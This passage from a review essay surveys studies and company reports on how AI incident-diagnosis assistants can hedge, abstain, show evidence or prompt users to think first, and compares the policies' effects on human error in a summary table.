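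People without AI did at least as well as those who had it, and they took about 1.6 minutes per question instead of about 2.1. So the hedges mostly undid damage the AI had caused. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system. One participant complained that it was "very non-committal".

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

A hedge should be more useful when the model's confidence determines whether it appears. Steyvers and colleagues tested this in their second experiment, in which the model's answers began with "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Readers were more confident in an answer when its wording was more confident. The researchers then selected the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, readers' estimates were more accurate and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

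However, the readers' own answers to the exam questions became no more accurate. They could tell when to doubt the model's answer but didn't have a better one. Across all the exam experiments, people gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

This may explain why accuracy improved in Kim and colleagues' experiment but not in the one with exam questions. Their participants could search the web when they doubted an answer, and those in the first-person group reported doing so for 34% of hedged answers compared with 23% of unhedged ones. The people answering exam questions had only the model's reply and their own knowledge. The experiments also differ in other ways, so this is an inference, but it supports giving people a way to check a guess, because doubt is more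 useful when they can act on it.

The choice of words matters as well. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer in a simulated trivia task, depending on the phrase that introduced it:

| Phrase | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
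| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

These figures are all multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the differences in the middle of the table could easily be due to chance. The extremes are clear, though, and people treated "I'm not sure" almost as a refusal to answer. If an assistant used that phrase for a diagnosis that was 60% likely, engineers might discard a lead worth checking. The figures measure whether people relied on an answer, not whether they were right to, so they don't show which phrase leads to the best decisions.

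### Percentages, highlighting and evidence labels

Assistants can also express uncertainty as a number or highlight the uncertain passage. Kim and colleagues summarise several earlier experiments of this kind. Showing an AI's numerical confidence helped people classify the sentiment of text and answer questions better. In a house-valuation task, a chart of the AI's uncertainty made people slow down and think more analytically. Other researchers highlighted the uncertain parts of AI-written code and search answers, and Kim and colleagues consider the results promising, particularly when the uncertainty estimates are well calibrated.

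People often misread probabilities and charts, and even experts do. Accurate signals of confidence also don't guarantee that people will accept good advice. In a study of music recommendations, accurate statements of confidence increased trust without encouraging over-reliance, but people could still rely on the system too little.

ARGUS provides a rare example of a confidence display that working engineers have judged. An early version asked the model how confident it was, but the answers were inconsistent and poorly calibrated. The current version applies a fixed rule instead. It divides the number of successful queries by the total number of queries:

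R = successful queries / all queries

It also counts how many of three background sources contributed to the report: written procedures, similar past incidents, and notes on the system. If every query succeeded and at least two background sources contributed, the label is "Very High". If at least 60% but not all of the queries succeeded and at least one source contributed, it is "High".

Two of the six engineers found the label useful, while three ignored it under stress or considered it harmful. One feared that showing high confidence too early would "guide the team into the wrong direction". Senja and colleagues attribute the split to the label measuring how well ARGUS gathered evidence, when the engineers who dismissed it wanted to know whether the diagnosis was right.

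By the rule, seven of the ten test-fault reports qualify for "Very High" and three for "High". Graders gave all three "High" diagnoses full marks for correctness, and the only two diagnoses they marked as partly correct were both in the "Very High" group. Ten cases are too few to prove that the label misleads people in general, but an engineer who had used it to decide which of these reports to double-check would have picked the wrong ones. Several engineers proposed that gaps in the evidence should lower the label but that nothing should raise it above what the evidence supports.

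### When every answer carries a warning

Hedges help a reader choose what to check only if the assistant hedges wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose an assistant gives 100 diagnoses, of which 80 are right. If it hedges eight of the right ones and 14 of the wrong ones, its hedged diagnoses are right 36% of the time and the others 92% of the time. An engineer with time for only a few checks can start with the hedged ones. If the assistant hedges all 100, the engineer can't use the hedges to decide which to check.

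Selective hedging also has a drawback, because readers may take an answer without a hedge as guaranteed. One of Kim and colleagues' participants said that if the AI seemed confident, they assumed it was correct most of the time. In this example, readers would give that extra trust to six wrong diagnoses.

Skitka tested a blanket warning in a second cockpit experiment, with 144 students. For half of them, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid. The warning made no difference to how many wrong instructions they followed. A second crew member didn't help either, although that person also had arithmetic problems to solve.

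Telling students during training that they must verify instructions also made no significant difference. Training that explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them did help. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. They still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions, though, and the training did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed.

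The "Verify" prompt was the same every time, like the footer on the Meta agent's replies. It is only partly comparable to a hedge, because it directed people to check without marking any particular instruction as doubtful. Kim and colleagues hedged only half of their answers, so their experiment doesn't show what happens when people see a hedge every time.

A team can use its own records to check whether its assistant's hedges are informative, by comparing how often hedged and unhedged diagnoses turned out to be right. If the two rates are about the same, the hedges don't show which diagnoses are more likely to be wrong, and engineers will be right to ignore them.

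## Which answer policies have reduced errors

When an assistant hedges, the engineer still sees its guess. The assistant can also hide the guess when it is unsure, show only the evidence behind it, or make the engineer commit to a view before seeing it. Hiding a wrong diagnosis, for instance, doesn't give the engineer the right one, and any of these policies works only if the engineer and the assistant together make better decisions.

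Experiments suggest that people behave differently when an assistant declines to answer than when they have no assistant. Designers often assume there is no difference when they estimate the benefit of withholding answers. They combine the assistant's accuracy on the cases it answers with the accuracy of people working alone on the cases it declines.

### Handing over a case without the guess

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) reports an early test with photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. The researchers asked 198 online participants whether each of 80 photographs contained an animal. An AI model had been too unsure to classify any of these photographs, and the researchers picked them so that its best guess was right for half of them. Each person saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a note that the model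 had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, and 20 with both.

People did best when they knew the model had deferred but couldn't see its prediction. They were right 61.9% of the time, compared with 58.4% when they saw no message. Bondi and colleagues suspect that the message made them concentrate harder. Seeing only the prediction lowered their accuracy by 8.7 percentage points when the model was wrong and raised it by 5.1 when the model was right. People also found the images the model got wrong harder to judge without its help. If the same is true of incidents, an assistant will tend to guess wrong on the ones where engineers are least able to spot the mistake.

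A later experiment with professionals was less encouraging. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat simulated patients who were struggling to breathe. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of them, much as an incident can have several causes. Clinicians treated three patients without AI and six with it. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see either all the AI's predictions or only some of them, with "the model defers to you" replacing those that were likely to mislead.

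The table covers only the predictions that the researchers had marked as likely to mislead.

| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Treated a condition the patient didn't have | Missed a condition the patient had |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The misleading prediction | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A notice that the AI had deferred | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding these predictions prevented the extra needless treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken the notice as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had ticked a box confirming that it didn't mean this. The predictions they could still see may also have drawn their attention to other conditions.

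An engineer could make the same mistake if an assistant identifies the database as the cause and leaves the payment service for the engineer to assess. Adding "payment service not assessed" to the report might not be enough, since the clinicians made the mistake despite an explicit notice. Adding a specific check of the payment service to the engineer's list would probably help more.

The experiment's design also favored withholding, because the researchers knew the correct diagnoses and could hide every wrong prediction. Only about 11% of the predictions they hid were correct. A real assistant would hide more correct answers and show some wrong ones. However, clinicians who had used decision-support tools before missed only slightly more conditions than they did without AI, so experience may help. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also included more physicians.

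In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested another worry about abstaining, that people will stop listening to an assistant that often has no answer. They had 455 people make eight financial decisions. For some participants, the AI gave no advice on two of the first six. On the last two decisions, where everyone got advice, people who considered themselves financial experts switched to the AI's recommendation 53.3% of the time if it had abstained earlier and 38.2% if it hadn't. For everyone else, acceptance was 68.1% with earlier abstentions and 73.4% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

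The self-rated experts seem to have found the AI less tiring when it sometimes withheld advice. Senior engineers might react the same way. But the advice in this experiment was always sound and the AI withheld it at random, so the result shows that the experts were more willing to take advice, not that they made fewer errors. With a less reliable assistant, that willingness could be harmful.

### Suppressing answers at Meta and Google

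Meta's *Leveraging AI for efficient incident response* (2024) describes an early tool that looked for the code change behind an incident. Simple rules, such as filtering by which team owned the affected code, narrowed thousands of recent changes to a few hundred. A small Llama 2 model then compared up to 20 changes at a time and picked five from each batch, repeating until only five remained. When Meta replayed past investigations, the final five included the change at fault in 42% of them.

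Meta also chose not to show engineers low-confidence answers, "sacrificing reach in favor of precision". It didn't publish how many answers this suppressed or whether engineers made fewer mistakes as a result.

*LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis Of Integration Test Failures At Google* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-Diagnose, a Google tool that reads the logs when a test of several connected programs fails. Its prompt forbids any conclusion if the logs contain nothing from the program that failed, so the decision to answer is based on whether the necessary evidence exists rather than on a confidence score. Three experts reviewed its output on 71 real failures and judged it accurate in 64 (90%). They counted an output as accurate if either the conclusion or any of the log lines it highlighted pointed to the cause, so the conclusions alone may have been less accurate.

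In all seven of the other cases, a crash had kept some of the logs from being saved. After its launch in May 2025, Auto-Diagnose ran nearly 225,000 times and replied about 20 times that it needed more information. One developer who got this reply asked, "Doesn't it have all the logs?" Some were missing because of the same kind of bug, which a plausible guess would have hidden from the developer.

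Twenty such replies is surprisingly few, given that logs were missing in seven of the 71 reviewed failures. Google may have fixed most of the bugs, or the model may often have ignored the instruction and drawn a conclusion anyway, but the published figures don't show which.

Google's rules also discourage abstaining to some extent. A tool that comments on code changes generally has to keep "Not helpful" clicks below 10% of its feedback. Auto-Diagnose is at 5.8%, but Ziftci and colleagues note that developers are very sensitive to unhelpful comments, and a reply that only asks for more logs can easily seem unhelpful.

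### Showing evidence without a verdict

The best experimental support for partial answers comes from Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). In the study, people checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker rated the sentences it was confident about and left the rest to people. On those remaining sentences, people working alone were right about 70% of the time, while the AI would have been right 60.5% of the time.

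The researchers then gave separate groups nine versions of the AI's help. Only one significantly improved average accuracy, from 69.3% without help to 73.3%. It showed the AI's search results and the passages it had selected as evidence, but not its reasoning or verdict. This version raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was right, and didn't lower it when the verdict was wrong.

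Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy to as much as 86% when the AI was right. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help, so there was no clear gain overall.

Offering a second possibility may not protect people from a wrong guess either. In an experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. This improved their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions the AI had got right, but not meaningfully on the 76 it had got wrong. So when an assistant labels its answer as a guess and names a rival explanation, people still need a check that can distinguish between the two.

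The evidence no longer made a difference when Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with more practised participants. Showing these participants the verdict and confidence along with everything else made them less accurate than giving them no help. Experienced engineers might likewise gain little from an assistant's evidence about alarms they know well.

In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026) showed reports on two real overnight test failures to six practitioners at Westermo, a maker of network equipment. The practitioners saw little value in the reports for simple or familiar failures, but more for unfamiliar ones and for less experienced colleagues. They repeatedly named the evidence section as one of the most useful parts and asked for direct links to the logs. The uncalibrated confidence figure was hard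 to interpret.

One participant worried that if the agent says something looks normal, "then you might not even think about looking there". Something similar may have happened to the clinicians. The group also suggested hiding the assumptions and limitations sections at first, although that is where the assistant would admit what it hadn't checked.

The Westermo survey measured how correct and useful the reports seemed. Nobody scored them against an independently confirmed cause, so a convincing wrong report could have received high marks. The ratings also varied a lot between the two failures.

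### Linking every claim to a query

Evidence helps only if it is real and relevant. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's newer tool, which therefore stores its evidence separately from the text it generates. Each record includes the source, the system and period searched, and whether the query worked. A query that timed out doesn't count as evidence. An empty result can count against a hypothesis, but only for the system and period that the query covered. Under these rules, an assistant couldn't treat a failed attempt to read the payment service's logs as a sign that the service was healthy.

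Before Diviner reports a conclusion, a second agent compares it with the stored evidence and sends back unsupported claims for further checks. If time runs out, engineers get a partial answer that lists the gaps. Diviner can't make repairs itself.

Meta used an AI judge, whose work experts audit, to score investigations by Diviner. Diviner found the exact cause in 45% of them and pointed in a useful direction in 60%. So in at least 15% it helped without identifying the cause, and a policy of giving either a full diagnosis or nothing would have lost that help. The reports averaged 80% for how well evidence supported their claims, so even strict rules about evidence didn't eliminate unsupported claims.

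Teams that used Diviner took about 52% less time to mitigate an incident after detecting it. This wasn't a randomised trial, so the incidents where people used Diviner may have differed from the others. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the evidence rules rather than from having an investigator that starts work immediately.

Amazon has a similar rule for the agent that investigates alarms for Kiro, its AI coding tool. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) reports that every claim the agent posts links to the query behind it. The agent only reads data in 96.9% of its tool calls, and engineers can require approval for the rest. In one example, an alarm went off at 2:33 am on a Sunday, and the agent posted its findings less than 14 minutes later.

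Somarouthu calls these findings a "defensible diagnosis", but they did not establish whether the cause was a software bug or a problem with adding capacity. In effect, the agent gave a good partial answer and recommended a next step, and the engineer made the decision.

The agent runs on a product that Amazon sells, and the figures describe its speed and how little it can damage, not how often it is right. Somarouthu admits to one failure, in the program that collects engineers' corrections, which "once accepted whatever text was pending". The system stores these corrections as lessons and adds them to every later session. Links to queries may not protect engineers from a bad lesson, because it can lead the agent to misread accurate data.

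### Making people think before they see the advice

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested whether people would make better use of AI advice if they had to think first. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI offered suggestions but misidentified that ingredient a quarter of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Before seeing the suggestion, others had to choose their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

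When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice immediately picked the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people using the designs that made them think first. Those designs also raised the share who picked the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. People without any AI got 49% of the same questions right, so thinking first recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

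The slower designs also didn't improve overall accuracy, which was 57% compared with 56%. Judging from the averages, people using them were right about five percentage points less often when the AI was right. A policy like this is therefore most useful when acting on a wrong answer does much more harm than missing a right one. People also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong if they were using designs they liked and trusted more, so a team that chose the most popular design could pick the wrong one.

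The three slower designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer works better than a short delay. Committing also has a drawback. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis of 27 people who answered before seeing an AI's answer. When the two answers differed, people adopted the AI's 81.8% of the time if they had little confidence in their own, but only 35.9% if they were very confident. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for whether each answer was right. An engineer who is sure of a wrong theory may similarly dismiss an assistant's correct one.

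Diviner typically takes seven minutes to produce a useful hypothesis, so an engineer could spend one of those minutes writing down their own without delaying the incident response. If the two hypotheses differ, the engineer could look for a check that would distinguish between them. I know of no study that has tested this approach with engineers, but it would be easy to add to an existing tool.

### Consulting several models

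When the Kiro agent faces an ambiguous judgement, it sends the question to models from three providers and gathers more evidence if their answers disagree. Somarouthu's account doesn't isolate the effect of this step, but Jain and colleagues tested a related idea by running their fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and using the share of matching verdicts as its confidence. If 62% or fewer of the verdicts matched, people rated the sentence instead.

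This sent about 15% of the sentences to people and raised overall accuracy from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%. When people also saw the AI's evidence, accuracy reached 91.3%. Several people rated each sentence and the majority decided, but an on-call engineer at 3 am can rarely get several opinions.

Disagreement was less useful when shown to people. In another version of the experiment, people read one AI argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't. They did no better than people without help, even when the AI's own verdict was right.

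Agreement between models is also weak evidence that they are right, because different models can make the same mistake. In Zhu and Pu's tests, all five models mistook the same later symptom for the cause. A team can reasonably investigate further when models disagree, but agreement doesn't justify skipping a check.

Dividing the work among several agents didn't clearly help at Westermo. A team of specialised agents, all running the same model, took about 130 seconds per report, compared with about 40 seconds for a single agent, and cost roughly twice as much. The practitioners saw no consistent difference in quality.

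### How the policies compare

No published randomised trial appears to have compared these policies during live incidents. Google A/B tested Incident Hypothesis during live incidents, but measured how the tool affected mitigation time, not how different answer policies affected errors.

The closest randomised trial with professionals concerns suspicious emails. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) found that security analysts who used Microsoft's agent gave 77% more accurate verdicts than a control group and didn't simply approve its warnings. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) mentions user experiments in which an assistant called Nissist cut on-call engineers' mitigation time by about 95% or more. Both the trial and these experiments compared working with a tool to working without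 it, so they don't show which answer policy reduces errors.

The table includes one benchmark result from earlier, on telling a model to rule out rival causes. It omits the experiments on hedging and the safeguards on actions because they address different parts of the problem.

| Policy | Source and setting | Type of evidence | Outcome measured | Effect | Cost in coverage or time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
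| Say that the AI deferred and hide its guess | Bondi and colleagues, wildlife photographs | Experiment | Accuracy on deferred images | 58.4% → 61.9% | People judge about 1% of all images |
| Hide misleading predictions | Jabbour and colleagues, simulated patients | Experiment | Correct treatment decisions | 50% → 55%, but 62% without AI | Some correct predictions hidden; more missed conditions than without AI |
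| Abstain on some decisions | Wolczynski and colleagues, personal finance | Experiment | Acceptance of later advice | Self-rated experts 38.2% → 53.3%; others 73.4% → 68.1% | No advice on 2 of 8 decisions |
| Show evidence without a verdict | Jain and colleagues, fact-checking | Experiment | Accuracy on sentences the AI was unsure about | 69.3% → 73.3%; no gain after practice | People must reach the verdict themselves |
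| Hand over when repeated answers disagree | Jain and colleagues, fact-checking | Experiment | Accuracy of people and AI combined | 87.7% → 89.3%, or 91.3% with evidence | People rate about 15% of sentences |
| Make people think first | Buçinca and colleagues, meal choices | Experiment | Following the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | 64% → 48%; no overall gain in accuracy | A 30-second wait in one design |
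| Tell the model to eliminate rival causes | Zhu and Pu, simulated agent failures | Benchmark | Unsupported answers from GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% → 13.9% | Needless abstentions 24.3% → 34.0% |
| Suppress low-confidence answers | Meta, code changes behind incidents | Company account | Cause among five suggestions | 42%; effect of suppression not published | Not published |
| Forbid conclusions when key logs are missing | Ziftci and colleagues, failed tests at Google | Company account | Experts' rating of 71 diagnoses | 90% accurate; no comparison without the rule | About 20 requests for more information |
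| Require evidence and allow partial answers | Ghosh and colleagues, incidents at Meta | Company account | Time from detection to mitigation | About 52% lower; not randomised | About 15 minutes to a final conclusion |
| Link claims to queries and consult three providers' models | Somarouthu, Kiro alarms at Amazon | Company account | Speed of one investigation | No measured effect on errors | Under 14 minutes in the example |
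| Report evidence, confidence and limitations | Jansson and colleagues, failed tests at Westermo | Company account, with university researchers | Perceived correctness and usefulness | Mixed ratings; no independent check | About 40 seconds with one agent, 130 with several |
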